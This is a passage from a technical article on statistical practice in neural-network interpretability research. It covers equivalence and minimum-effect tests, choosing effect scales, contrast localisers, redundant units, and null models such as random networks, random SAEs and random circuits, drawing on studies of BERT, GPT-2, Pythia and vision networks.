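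One possible objection is that ablation is an experiment, and the psychologists mostly exempted experiments from this argument. Meehl (1990) wrote that his argument does not apply to purely experimental studies, and Oakes (1975), in *On the Alleged Falsity of the Null Hypothesis*, made the same distinction between true experiments and comparisons of self-selected groups. But the exemption makes sense because a treatment may have no causal route to the outcome. A new pill, for example, might do nothing at all for a disease. Researchers can't check for such a route by inspecting the patient, but in a neural network they can trace the connections from a unit to the output.

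Meehl's argument applies to claims about correlation, for instance that an SAE latent is more active in polite text. Polite text also tends to be more formal and to use longer sentences, so a latent that responds to either will correlate with politeness. Meehl called this background of real but uninteresting correlations the "crud factor", and admitted that nobody knew how large it was. *Crud (Re)Defined* warns that psychologists can use it as an excuse to disregard results they don't want. Interpretability researchers have less reason to do this, because they can calculate the correlation with politeness for every latent in the SAE and check whether the one they are interested in stands out.

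### When the effect is exactly zero

Some sites in a patching sweep have exactly zero effect on the output, and they can be the majority. Suppose a researcher patches every head at every position of "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", using a corrupted version that replaces the second "John" with "Mary". GPT-2 small splits the sentence into 14 tokens, which gives $14 \times 144 = 2{,}016$ patching sites. The two versions first differ at the tenth token. Because heads attend only to current and earlier positions, all activations at the first nine positions are the same in both runs, so patching any of those 1,296 sites changes nothing. At positions 10 to 13, the 12 heads in the last layer also have no effect, because no later layer can carry their output to the final position, where the network predicts the name. These 48 sites bring the total with zero effect to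 1,344.

The null hypothesis is therefore exactly true at 1,344 sites, two thirds of the total. But no test is needed to establish this, and including these sites in a correction for multiple comparisons makes the correction stricter for no reason.

Units that never activate are another exception. Many networks use a function called ReLU, which turns every negative input into zero, so a neuron whose input is always negative contributes nothing. SAE latents usually have a similar cutoff, and some never activate. GPT-2's neurons use a smoother function that returns about −0.16 for an input of −1 and −0.004 for an input of −3, so they still contribute slightly for such inputs.

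It is hard to tell from a sample whether a latent never activates or just rarely does. A latent that activates on one prompt in 100,000 has about a 90% chance of not activating on any of 10,000 prompts. If it adds 5 logits when it does activate, its mean effect over all prompts is 0.00005 logits, which almost anyone would dismiss. Estimating how often such a latent activates, and its mean effect when it does, is more informative.

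Some experimental designs also guarantee that effects cancel exactly. Suppose a neuron adds twice its activation to the logit of "Mary", and its activation is 1 on half of the prompts and 3 on the other half. Replacing the activation with its mean of 2 raises the logit by 2 on the first half and lowers it by 2 on the second. The effects average to zero, although the logit changes on every prompt and the mean *absolute* effect is 2 logits. The mean effect is zero whenever the score depends linearly on the activation and the researcher averages the activation over the same prompts used in the test.

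In practice the number of prompts is also limited. With a million prompts and a standard deviation of 0.2 logits, the smallest mean effect that typically reaches significance is about 0.0004 logits. So not every test rejects, but a failure to reject mostly shows that the sample was too small to detect the effect.

A test against zero can still establish an effect's sign, which is useful if the question is whether a head promotes the right name or suppresses it. The test doesn't show whether the effect is large enough to be worth studying.

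### Setting a smallest effect of interest

For a better null hypothesis, the researcher must decide in advance how large an effect has to be to matter. This threshold is the *smallest effect of interest*, $\Delta$, and any effect below it counts as negligible. For the head with a mean effect of 0.01 logits and a standard deviation of 0.2, on a task where the network's logit difference is 3.5, $\Delta$ could be 0.05.

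An *equivalence test* reverses the usual burden of proof. Its null hypothesis is that the effect is at least as large as $\Delta$ in one direction or the other, so rejecting it shows that the effect is negligible. The standard procedure, which Lakens, in *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, describes in detail, consists of two one-sided tests, one against each boundary:

$$z_L = \frac{\bar{x} + \Delta}{s/\sqrt{n}}, \qquad z_U = \frac{\bar{x} - \Delta}{s/\sqrt{n}}$$

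At a level of 0.05, the effect is negligible if $z_L$ is at least 1.645 and $z_U$ is at most −1.645. As Lakens notes, one can also check whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between $-\Delta$ and $\Delta$. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each of the two tests allows a 5% error on its own side. If the observed mean happens to be 0.01 at every sample size, the results are:

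| Prompts | Standard error | $z$ against zero | p-value against zero | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.040 | 0.25 | 0.80 | −0.056 to 0.076 | Undecided |
| 100 | 0.020 | 0.5 | 0.62 | −0.023 to 0.043 | Negligible |
| 10,000 | 0.002 | 5 | 0.0000006 | 0.007 to 0.013 | Negligible, but not zero |

With 25 prompts, it would be a mistake to read the p-value of 0.80 as "no effect", because the data are compatible with an effect of 0.07. With 100 prompts, the p-value is still far from significant, but the equivalence test rules out effects of 0.05 or more. With 10,000 prompts, the p-value is tiny and the head would look like a discovery in a table of significant heads, but the equivalence test still rules out effects of 0.05 or more.

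Lakens gives a similar example with people. Researchers tire volunteers by making them carry heavy boxes, and want to check that this doesn't affect their mood. The mean mood of the two groups differs by 0.32 points, and the smallest difference of interest is 0.5. With 15 people per group, neither the test against zero nor the equivalence test is significant. With 200 per group and the same means, both are (p = 0.003 and p = 0.048).

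To show that an effect is large enough to matter, a researcher can use a *minimum-effect test*, whose null hypothesis is that the effect lies between $-\Delta$ and $\Delta$. The researcher rejects it if the whole 95% interval is outside that range. This takes more data than a test against zero. If a head has an observed mean effect of 0.08 and the same standard deviation of 0.2, 25 prompts are enough to rule out zero, but ruling out 0.05 takes 171. Either test can take far more prompts when the effect is very close to the threshold. Showing that an effect of 0.049 is below 0.05 would take about 108,000, and a difference that small is unlikely to matter.

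Whether corrections for multiple comparisons make sense also depends on the null hypothesis. Cohen cites Frank Schmidt's argument that if the hypothesis of zero effect is always false, rejecting it is never a false positive, so correcting for multiple tests reduces power to guard against an error that can't happen. This is right for tests against zero, except when the effect is exactly zero or the estimate has the wrong sign. It doesn't apply to minimum-effect tests. Most of GPT-2 small's heads could easily have effects below a minimum of 0.05 on a given task, and declaring one of them important would be an ordinary false positive.

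All of this depends on the threshold $\Delta$, which has no standard value. One way to choose it is to calculate how much a change of that size would alter the network's behaviour. At a logit difference of 3.5, the right name gets 97.07% of the two names' combined probability. Lowering the difference by 0.05 reduces this to 96.92%, which seems safe to ignore for most purposes. Researchers have to choose the threshold before they see the results, or they can pick one that makes a favourite head important. *When are scientific findings deemed practically or theoretically relevant?* (2025), a review of minimum-effect tests, found that researchers sometimes set the threshold after collecting the data.

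Many negligible effects can add up to a large one. The 26-head circuit for the indirect-object task fell 0.46 logits short of the full network, so the other 118 heads contributed an average of about 0.004 logits each. Each of them could pass an equivalence test with a threshold of 0.05 logits, although their combined effect is nine times that threshold. Showing that a group of units is negligible therefore requires ablating the whole group at once.

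### Choosing a scale for the effect

The meaning of a 0.05 threshold depends on the scale, and interpretability researchers use several. The raw logit difference is the easiest to interpret because adding 0.05 to it multiplies the odds of the right name by about 1.05, whatever the odds were before.

Reporting the share of the effect that a patch recovers makes it easier to compare tasks with different logit differences, but the share depends on how much damage the corruption did. A patch that restores 0.05 logits recovers 0.7% of the effect if the corruption reduced the logit difference by 7, and 10% if it reduced it by 0.5. A milder corruption can therefore produce larger shares even when the effects in logits are no larger.

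To include the rest of the vocabulary, researchers often use the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which measures how far an intervention moves the whole distribution over next tokens:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_t P(t)\ln\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

Here $P(t)$ is the original probability of token $t$ and $Q(t)$ is its probability after the intervention. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so effects on different prompts can't cancel when averaged. This also makes a test against zero pointless, because the mean is positive if any prompt's output changes at all.

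KL divergence doesn't show whether the intervention helped or hurt, and it includes changes unrelated to the task. It also depends on how confident the network was. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and ablating a head lowers the logit difference by 0.5. The divergence is 0.004 if the difference was 3.5 before the ablation, but 0.031, more than seven times as large, if the tokens were tied.

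Psychologists often use *standardised* effects, which divide the mean by the standard deviation. This is sensible for a questionnaire score with arbitrary units. For the head in the example, the standardised effect is 0.01/0.2 = 0.05, and $z$ is this number times $\sqrt{n}$. But a standardised effect measures consistency as much as size. A head that adds 0.001 logits with a standard deviation of 0.0005 has a standardised effect of 2, while a head that adds 1 logit with a standard deviation of 2 has a standardised effect of 0.5. Most people would consider the second head far more important.

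Standardised effects also depend on how much data goes into each observation. Suppose a latent's activation is higher by 0.1 in polite responses than in neutral ones, with a standard deviation of 1 from token to token. The standardised effect is 0.1, which is small by the usual conventions. If the researcher first averages the 200 tokens in each response, the difference in means is still 0.1, but the standard deviation shrinks. With a correlation of 0.3 between tokens from the same response, the standard deviation falls to 0.55 and the standardised effect rises to 0.18. With a correlation of 0.01, the standard deviation falls to 0.12 and the effect rises to 0.82, which counts as large. Averaging alone changes the standardised effect, so an effect per response isn't comparable with one per token.

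### Ranking units with a t-test

Standardised effects are more common in interpretability than they seem, because a ranking by t-statistic is a ranking by standardised effect. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, used one to look for units that specialise in language. They borrowed the *localiser* from neuroscience, which finds language areas in a person's brain by comparing activity while the person reads sentences and while they read strings of made-up words. AlKhamissi and colleagues gave language models 240 sentences and 240 such strings, each 12 words long, and recorded the vector that comes out of every layer. In Llama-3-8B, this gives 32 layers times 4,096 numbers, or 131,072 units. For each unit, they calculated the statistic from Welch's t-test:

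$$t = \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{sentences}} - \bar{x}_{\text{non-words}}}{\sqrt{s^2_{\text{sentences}}/240 + s^2_{\text{non-words}}/240}}$$

They then selected the units with the highest values, up to 1% of the total. This doesn't test any hypothesis about individual units, since 1% of them are selected whatever the p-values are. The number of sentences is the same for every unit, so the ranking depends only on the difference in means and the spread within each condition. If a unit's mean activation differs by 2 between conditions and has a standard deviation of 4 in each, $t$ is about 5.5. A unit with a difference of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.1 has a $t$ of about 11 and ranks higher, although its activation changes by a twentieth as much.

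The ranking also doesn't separate a unit's response to language from its response to other differences between sentences and made-up words, such as how common the tokens are. It leaves out what the rest of the network does with the unit's activation, because an activation contrast can't measure that.

For one analysis, AlKhamissi and colleagues did use p-values. They measured each layer's selectivity by summing $1 - p$ over the units that were significant after correction and dividing by the number of units in the layer. Every term in the sum is between 0.95 and 1, so the index is approximately the share of units that are significant. It would tend to rise with more sentences even if the network stayed the same, so it is useful for comparing layers within one experiment but not experiments of different sizes.

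The real evidence came from ablation, which showed that the ranking did find units that matter for language in all ten models where the researchers tried it. Removing 0.125% of the units, chosen by the ranking, lowered scores on three language benchmarks by an average of 0.8 standard deviations, compared with 0.1 for the same number of randomly chosen units. With 1% removed, Mistral-7B continued "The quick brown fox" with "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool".

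It worked less well for other abilities. AlKhamissi and colleagues used hard and easy arithmetic to find units for reasoning, and stories about false beliefs and outdated photographs to find units for understanding other minds. The results varied between models. The story test has only ten stories of each kind, and with so few, about 1% of units would have a $t$ above 2.5 even if no unit distinguished between the two kinds. Selecting the top 1% therefore produces a list of units that look selective even if none are.

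Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) followed up in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, which tested 11 language models and 5 models that also process images. Ablating the top 1% of units did not reduce performance significantly more than ablating random units or the lowest-ranked ones. On a mathematics benchmark, ablating the lowest-ranked units did significantly more damage than ablating the top 1%. Ablating units from the arithmetic localiser also hurt performance on stories about beliefs more than ablating units from the belief localiser did.

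The non-significant comparisons are weak evidence by themselves, because each benchmark has at most 11 models and showing that a difference is negligible takes an equivalence test. The reversed results are harder to dismiss, and they suggest that the contrast is a poor guide to which units matter for these tasks. The reversal may have occurred because Jamaa and colleagues ablated units by setting them to zero, which is a drastic change if the lowest-ranked units have large negative activations.

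The alternative is to rank units by their effect on the output. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* does this for 46 tasks in language and in formal, physical and social reasoning, using a gradient-based estimate of each neuron's effect on the logit difference. Ablating the top 0.1% of neurons for one task reduced accuracy by 25.9% on other tasks of the same kind, and by 2.5% on tasks of different kinds. For social reasoning, the figures were 7.9% and 2.0%. This is a much clearer separation than the localisers achieved. But the models were mostly larger and the units were neurons rather than layer outputs, so it's unclear how much of the improvement comes from the ranking.

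### When two units do the same job

Even a perfectly measured effect on the output can be misleading if the network has a backup. Suppose an output is 1 if unit A *or* unit B is 1, and both units copy the same input. When the input is 1:

| Ablated | A | B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ablating either unit A or unit B alone has exactly zero effect on every prompt. An equivalence test would classify both units as negligible with any threshold and after very few prompts, because the effect doesn't vary. Yet the output depends entirely on these two units, either of which is sufficient on its own. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this *overdetermination* and considers it a bigger problem for causal methods than a lack of statistical corrections.

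The equivalence test correctly shows that ablating A makes no difference *while B is intact*, but it doesn't show that A has no role. If a researcher patches in the other direction, starting from a corrupted input of 0, restoring A alone brings the output back to 1, which is the full effect. A researcher can also change the estimand by ablating B at random in half of the runs. Ablating A then changes the output in the runs where B is missing, so its mean effect is 0.5.

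Testing units in pairs would reveal this kind of backup directly. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads, which is manageable, but it has 487,344 groups of three, and larger groups would also need testing because even the three name movers together had backups. Testing every group quickly becomes impractical, so researchers need some idea of which units might do the same job.

A large effect can also mislead. If a unit has the same activation on every prompt and later layers rely on that constant, setting it to zero could ruin the network's performance on the indirect-object task, although the unit carries no information about the prompt. Removing the whole set of language units raises a similar problem. AlKhamissi and colleagues point out that a model without them can't understand its input, so it fails at any task given in words. A collapse in its mathematics score therefore wouldn't show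 that they are mathematics units.

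## Comparing against random networks, random circuits and shuffled labels

Suppose a probe on one layer of a language model sorts film reviews into positive and negative with 70% accuracy. Guessing would give 50%, and with enough reviews a significance test easily rules out guessing. But it is hard to set a smallest effect of interest, because it isn't clear how far above 50% the accuracy must be to count as evidence that the network has learned something about sentiment. Reviews contain words like "terrible", which a probe could detect in almost any scrambled version of the text.

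Training the same kind of probe on a network that has learned nothing is more informative. If that probe also reaches 70%, the original result is no evidence of learning. Such a network is an example of a *null model*, which is a network, circuit or dataset that lacks the claimed structure. The researcher runs the whole analysis on the null model and checks whether the original result is larger than the null model's result, instead of larger than zero. The dead salmon was a null model for brain scans. A researcher can make 100 random copies of a small network in minutes, but can't make copies of a volunteer's brain that differ only in having learned nothing.

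### The Monte Carlo p-value

Suppose the researcher runs the analysis on $B$ null models and gets the results $T_1, \dots, T_B$, while the real network gives $T_{\text{obs}}$. The *Monte Carlo p-value* is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \geq T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}$$

where the second term in the numerator counts the null results that are at least as large as the real one. If probes on three of 100 random networks do at least as well as the probe on the trained network, the p-value is 4/101, or about 0.04.

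The added ones count the real network. If the real network were another draw from the same distribution as the null models, it would be equally likely to take any of the $B+1$ places in the ranking, so the probability of being among the top four of 101 would be 4/101. This works for any $B$, but the p-value can't be smaller than $1/(B+1)$. That minimum is 0.0099 with 100 null models and 0.048 with 20. With ten, no result can be significant at 0.05, however large the effect. Without the added ones, the formula gives a p-value of zero whenever the real network comes first, which would mean that chance could never produce such a result.

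A p-value at the floor also doesn't show how far the real network is ahead of the random ones. If probes on 100 random networks have a mean accuracy of 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.02, an accuracy of 0.70 on the real network is five standard deviations above the mean and 0.90 is 15 above. Both results have a p-value of 0.0099.

The null hypothesis, taken literally, is that the trained network is one more random network. Like the hypothesis of zero effect, this is false before anyone runs the test, because training has changed the weights. A trained network can therefore beat every random one by a trivial margin. If the random networks' accuracies have a mean of 0.600 and a standard deviation of 0.001, an accuracy of 0.605 is five standard deviations above the mean, but the gain is only half a percentage point. Researchers should report this gain as well as the p-value.

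### What each null model keeps

The conclusion depends on which structure the null model removes and which it keeps:

| Null model | Keeps | Removes | Beating it is evidence that |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights randomised | Architecture and inputs | Everything the network learned | Training produced the result |
| One block reinitialised | All other trained weights | What that block learned | The result depends on that block |
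| Activations rotated at random | Distances and angles between activation vectors | Alignment with single units | Single units matter, not just the layer as a whole |
| Labels shuffled | The network and its activations | The link between inputs and labels | The activations predict the labels |
| Random circuits of equal size | The trained network and the number of edges | The choice of edges | The chosen edges are better than arbitrary ones |

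Some of these are useless for certain claims. A random rotation multiplies every activation vector $x$ by a matrix $Q$ for which $Q^\top Q$ is the identity. If a linear probe with weights $w$ gives the score $w^\top x$, a probe with weights $Qw$ gives the same score on the rotated activations, since

$$(Qw)^\top (Qx) = w^\top Q^\top Q x = w^\top x$$

A linear probe can therefore do equally well before and after the rotation, so the comparison doesn't test anything. The same null model is a demanding test of a claim about a single unit. Suppose one unit in a layer of 768 has an activation of 1 for French text and 0 for English text, while the others don't distinguish between the languages. A random rotation spreads this difference over all 768 units, with a typical size of $1/\sqrt{768} \approx 0.036$ in each. If the original layer has a unit that separates the languages much better than any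 unit in the rotated versions, language is aligned with that unit.

Shuffling the labels breaks the link between reviews and sentiment, so it shows what accuracy the probe can reach by luck. But a probe on a random network can also beat that accuracy, because the network's activations still depend on the words in the review. To find out whether training matters, the researcher has to compare the trained network with a random one.

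### Probing networks that have learned nothing

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* begins with a version of the salmon study on a BERT network whose weights were all randomised. The network processed 300 sentences from film reviews, and the analysis correlated sentiment with the main directions of variation in each layer. Some correlations had p-values below 0.05. These p-values were deliberately left uncorrected for multiple comparisons, and correcting them would probably have left none of the correlations significant. A probe trained on the same activations also predicted sentiment better than guessing, which is harder to attribute to chance.

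The paper distinguishes four kinds of failure, and a correction for multiple comparisons addresses only part of the first. It treats an explanation as a simplified model that answers questions about the network, for example what the output would be if a researcher ablated a certain head. The average error of an explanation $e$ is

$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\left[D(q(f), S_e(q))\right]$$

where $\mu$ is a distribution of questions, $q(f)$ is the network's true answer to the question $q$, $S_e(q)$ is the explanation's answer, and $D$ measures the difference between the two. The researcher also has to decide which explanations to allow, such as all circuits or all linear probes. The four failures are:

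1. *Estimation error.* The result changes with the sample, the seed or the settings, or the researcher has run many tests without correcting for them.
2. *Misspecification.* Even the best of the allowed explanations has a large error, for instance when a linear probe looks for something that the network represents along a curve.
3. *Non-identifiability.* Several incompatible explanations have the same lowest error, as when an output needs only one of two units and a circuit with either unit is perfectly faithful.
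4. *A mismatch between measurement and claim.* A researcher shows that a probe can read a concept from the activations, and reports that the network computes the concept.

The random BERT combines the first and the fourth. Null models can expose many cases of the fourth, but they don't help with non-identifiability, which the paper considers the deeper problem. If two incompatible circuits are equally faithful, they will beat random circuits by the same margin. To choose between them, a researcher has to test the network further, usually by intervening on more of its parts.

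Three probing experiments show how much the results depend on the null model. In each, the paper compares a pretrained network with 100 random ones, layer by layer.

The first experiment again uses film reviews, with a linear probe predicting the sentiment of 1,000 sentences from each layer of BERT's activations, averaged over the tokens. Probes on every layer of the pretrained network beat guessing by a wide margin, but none did significantly better than probes on the random networks at the 0.05 level. So for each layer, at least five of the 100 random networks did as well as the pretrained one.

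Random networks can do this because they still give each word its own fixed vector. The average over a sentence then depends on how often each word appears, so the probe can learn which words go with praise. Many researchers would have reported the probe's success against guessing as a discovery, but it is no evidence that BERT learned anything about sentiment. BERT may still have learned something, and its lead over the random networks grew in the later layers.

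In the second experiment, a probe predicts each token's part of speech, such as noun or verb, using 500 sentences. The baseline this time is to always guess the most common class. When random networks are the baseline instead, only BERT's middle layers remain significantly better, and by a much smaller margin. The other layers also contain information about parts of speech, but so do random layers, because they preserve the token's identity. That can be enough to predict its part of speech, since a word like "the" is nearly always an article.

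The third experiment tests a claim that language models have a map of the world. The probe predicts a place's latitude and longitude from Pythia-160M's activations on its name. The null models keep the trained token embeddings and randomise only the layers above them. The score is $R^2$, the share of the variation in coordinates that the probe explains. The embeddings alone reach about 0.45, about 100 standard deviations better than guessing. Random layers lower this to about 0.38 by the end of the network. The trained layers score slightly higher than the random ones, and by the final layers the gap is about 25 standard deviations.

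The paper concludes that the network learns to represent space beyond what is in the embeddings. The comparison with random layers doesn't establish this by itself. Random layers damage the information in the embeddings, so trained layers could score higher just by preserving it. Showing that the trained layers add something requires an $R^2$ above the embeddings' 0.45, not just above the random layers' 0.38.

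The paper also states that no such artefacts can remain if the null models randomise all the weights. This is too strong. Another random network tested against the 100 will have a p-value of 0.05 or less about 5% of the time, and the chance of such a p-value in at least one layer is higher. Like any significance test, the comparison limits how often random networks produce discoveries but doesn't reduce the rate to zero.

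### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) produce thousands of latents, so researchers often use a language model to describe and score them. The model reads passages on which a latent is active and writes a description, such as "words about measurements". A model then uses the description to predict where the latent is active in other passages, and the score measures how accurate those predictions are. A high score suggests that the latent has a consistent meaning, and many researchers have taken this as a sign that the SAE found something the network uses.

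Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia networks with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on each original network and on several random versions. One version was the network before any training. In two others, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers, matching the mean and variance of each weight matrix. One of these two kept the trained embeddings and the other did not. As a control, they used the trained network but gave it a new random vector for every token, even when a token repeated.

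For each SAE, they scored 100 latents by how well the descriptions separated correctly marked tokens from incorrectly marked ones. In the largest network, the trained and random versions had overlapping scores, while the control scored close to chance. In the smaller networks, the random versions scored relatively low, in line with earlier work on a one-layer transformer.

The control is important for interpreting the result. If the method could invent a plausible description for any set of numbers, the control would have scored well too. The random networks differ from it in that each token has a consistent vector, so the scores probably reflect real patterns in the text. Those patterns can survive random layers. Suppose an input $x$ is a sum of a few directions from a long list, plus some noise:

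$$x = Dz + \varepsilon$$

Here the columns of $D$ are the directions, most entries of $z$ are zero, and $\varepsilon$ is the noise. Multiplying by a random weight matrix $W$ gives $Wx = (WD)z + W\varepsilon$. This changes the directions, but the same few entries of $z$ are nonzero, so an SAE can still find them. In small simulations, Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks can make their inputs look sparser than they were. They leave open which of the two explanations matters more in transformers.

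A different measure did separate the networks. For each latent, they calculated the entropy of its activation over tokens,

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \ln p_t$$

where $p_t$ is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token $t$, among the passages where it is most active. A latent that responds only to "of" has an entropy of zero, and one that responds equally to eight different tokens has an entropy of $\ln 8 \approx 2.1$. In the trained networks, the entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract features. In the random ones it stayed lower and didn't rise in this way. High entropy isn't the same as abstraction, since the control had the highest entropy of all and its latents were meaningless. But together with a good description score, it is better evidence of learning than the score alone.

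Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a null model that keeps the trained network and randomises parts of the SAE. They set either the weights that detect latents or the directions that rebuild the activation to random values, froze them, and trained the rest. In a milder version, they let each direction move during training but kept its cosine similarity with its random starting point at 0.8 or more. They report that these baselines match ordinary SAEs, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for descriptions and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts in the network.

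The close matches come mainly from the milder version. The SAE with completely fixed directions had an editing score of 0.57 to 0.62, compared with about 0.72 to 0.74 for the ordinary SAE. It explained 58% of the variance in the activations, compared with 79% for the milder version and 85% for an ordinary SAE.

A cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a large rotation, 37 degrees. The layer studied has 2,304 dimensions and the SAE has 73,728 latents. If the starting directions are uniformly random, the one closest to a given feature will typically have a cosine similarity of only 0.09 with it. Rotating that direction 37 degrees towards the feature can raise the similarity to 0.67, just short of the 0.7 that Paulo and Belrose required to count two latents as the same. The mild baseline therefore shows that an SAE can score well with directions that stay close to random ones, but this SAE has still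 learned something.

Null models can show that a score is too easy to achieve, but they can't show what an SAE has missed. To measure that, Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time. When some directions were much more common than others, all four types of SAE they tested explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, mostly the common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%.

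### Number detectors in an untrained network

The same problem arose earlier in research on vision. Some nerve cells in monkeys respond most strongly to a particular number of objects. Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder (2019), in *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network*, looked for similar units in a network trained only to recognise objects in photographs. They showed it pictures of dots, using 16 numbers from 1 to 30. To separate number from appearance, they made three sets of pictures that differed in the size, spacing and shape of the dots. Each set had seven pictures of each number, for a total of 336.

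Nasr and colleagues ran a two-way analysis of variance on each of the 37,632 units in the last layer before the classifier. This tests whether a unit's mean response differs between numbers, whether it differs between picture sets, and whether the effect of number differs between picture sets. A unit counted as number-selective if the first effect was significant at 0.01 and the other two were not. This was true of 3,601 units, or 9.6%. They concluded that a sense of number can emerge from learning to see objects.

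Zhang and Wu (2020), in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, ran the same analysis on the same architecture with random weights and found that 12.8% of the units were number-selective. The original result is therefore no evidence that training on objects creates such units. When they repeated the analysis on a trained network using more pictures, the share of number-selective units fell to about 2% with 20 pictures per combination and to zero with 80. They attribute the original finding to testing so many units with too few pictures.

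Their comparison with a random network is convincing, but their diagnosis isn't. If no unit responded to anything about the pictures and the test's assumptions held, about $0.01 \times 0.99 \times 0.99 \approx 1\%$ of units, or around 370, would meet the criterion by chance, however many pictures were used. Chance therefore explains neither a share of 9.6% nor a share of zero. A simpler explanation for the decline is that the criterion requires two non-significant effects. With enough pictures, even a tiny effect of dot size or shape becomes significant, so more units fail.

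Zhang and Wu also trained a network to recognise the number of dots. In that network, 68% of the units were number-selective, and about 60% still were with 100 pictures per combination. So units in the object network probably depend more on the dots' appearance than a true number detector would. A researcher could measure this dependence directly by reporting how much of each unit's variation comes from number and how much from the picture set, since these shares don't systematically change as the number of pictures grows.

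Other researchers treated number-tuned units in a random network as a discovery. In *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2020) shuffled the trained weights within each layer of AlexNet, an image classifier, and still found units tuned to number. Newborn animals can estimate numbers too, and Jang and colleagues suggest that the ability may not require learning. Zhang and Wu think finding such units in a random network discredits the analysis, whereas Jang and colleagues think it supports a theory about brains. Both can be right, because they are testing different claims. The units may respond to number in some sense even if training on objects is not the reason.

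Training changes these units in ways that the count doesn't capture. *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network* examined the network from the 2019 study before and after training. Before training, more of the number-selective units preferred the smallest or largest numbers, and their average responses were more variable. In monkeys, intermediate numbers are better represented. A null model that reproduces the headline result is still useful, because researchers can look for features of the result that it doesn't reproduce.

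### Five tests for circuits

A random network can't complete the sentence about Mary and John, so it isn't much use for judging a circuit that supposedly does this. Shi and colleagues instead compared circuits with other circuits in the same trained network. Theirs seems to have been the first suite of statistical tests for circuits. They applied it to six:

- two circuits in transformers that a compiler had built from short programs, so that the correct circuit was known
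- an *induction* circuit, which continues a repeated sequence, in a two-layer network
- a *docstring* circuit, which predicts the next variable name in the documentation of a Python function, in a four-layer network
- the indirect-object and later-year circuits in GPT-2 small.

Three of the tests are idealised, because they compare a circuit with a perfect one. In the *equivalence* test, the null hypothesis is that the circuit and the full network are about equally likely to score higher on a random prompt, meaning that the circuit does better with probability between 0.4 and 0.6. In the *independence* test, the researcher removes the circuit. The null hypothesis is that the score of what remains is statistically independent of the full network's score, as it should be if the circuit contains everything the network uses for the task.

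The *minimality* test looks for unnecessary edges. Shi and colleagues added a random path to the circuit, removed one of the added edges, and recorded how much the score changed. They repeated this 1,000 to 10,000 times to get a distribution of score changes for edges that presumably do nothing. The null hypothesis for an edge of the original circuit is that removing it changes the score more than at least 90% of these random removals do. If the test rejects this for any edge after correcting for the number of edges, the circuit isn't minimal.

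The other two tests are more flexible. *Sufficiency* requires the circuit to be more faithful than at least 90% of random circuits, whose size the researcher can choose. Shi and colleagues drew 100 random circuits, so a circuit has to beat at least 96 to pass at a level of 0.05. *Partial necessity* requires that removing the circuit does more damage than removing a random one. The results were as follows, with random circuits from the whole network in the last column:

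| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality | Partial necessity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass | Not reported |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Later year | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Unclear | Fail |

It is unclear whether the docstring circuit is minimal, because it is listed as a pass in the main text, but in the appendix fewer than half of its edges differ significantly from the random ones. All four discovered circuits passed the partial necessity test when the random circuits came only from edges outside the tested circuit.

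In the sufficiency test, the indirect-object and later-year circuits beat random circuits that contained 90% of the network. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a random circuit probably works well only if it includes all the important edges. If there are 30 important edges and the random circuit includes each with a probability of 0.9, it will include all of them only $0.9^{30} \approx 4\%$ of the time. The test shows that the published circuits are not arbitrary, but it can't show that they are the best available. Shi and colleagues removed about 20% of the edges from the indirect-object circuit and 50% from the later-year circuit with little effect on faithfulness.

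In Shi and colleagues' test of partial necessity, removing either of the two circuits in GPT-2 small did more damage than removing everything. This happened when they replaced activations with values from a corrupted prompt, but not when they set activations to zero. They conclude that the damage from removing a circuit isn't enough to judge it by.

### Passing a test by failing to reject

In Shi and colleagues' three idealised tests, the null hypothesis is that the circuit has the desired property, so a circuit passes if the test fails to reject. A circuit is therefore more likely to pass when there is less data. The equivalence test that Lakens describes works the opposite way, because the researcher has to reject the hypothesis that the difference is large before claiming that it is small.

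Suppose a circuit scores higher than the full network on only 20% of prompts, outside the allowed range of 40% to 60%. With ten prompts, the equivalence test rejects the circuit if it wins on at most one prompt or at least nine. This happens 38% of the time, so the circuit passes 62% of the time. With 100 prompts, it passes less than 1% of the time. A pass is therefore informative only if the test had enough power to detect a bad circuit, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study the power of the equivalence and independence tests.

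Sample size matters most for the induction circuit, the only discovered circuit to pass the independence test. It may have passed because its dataset has just 40 sequences. The measure of dependence was 0.001 for both the induction circuit (p = 0.67) and the indirect-object circuit (p = 0.01), which failed. For the later-year circuit, which failed most clearly, the measure was even smaller and rounded to 0.000. These values aren't strictly comparable between tasks, but they give no sign that the induction circuit is closer to independence than the circuits that failed.

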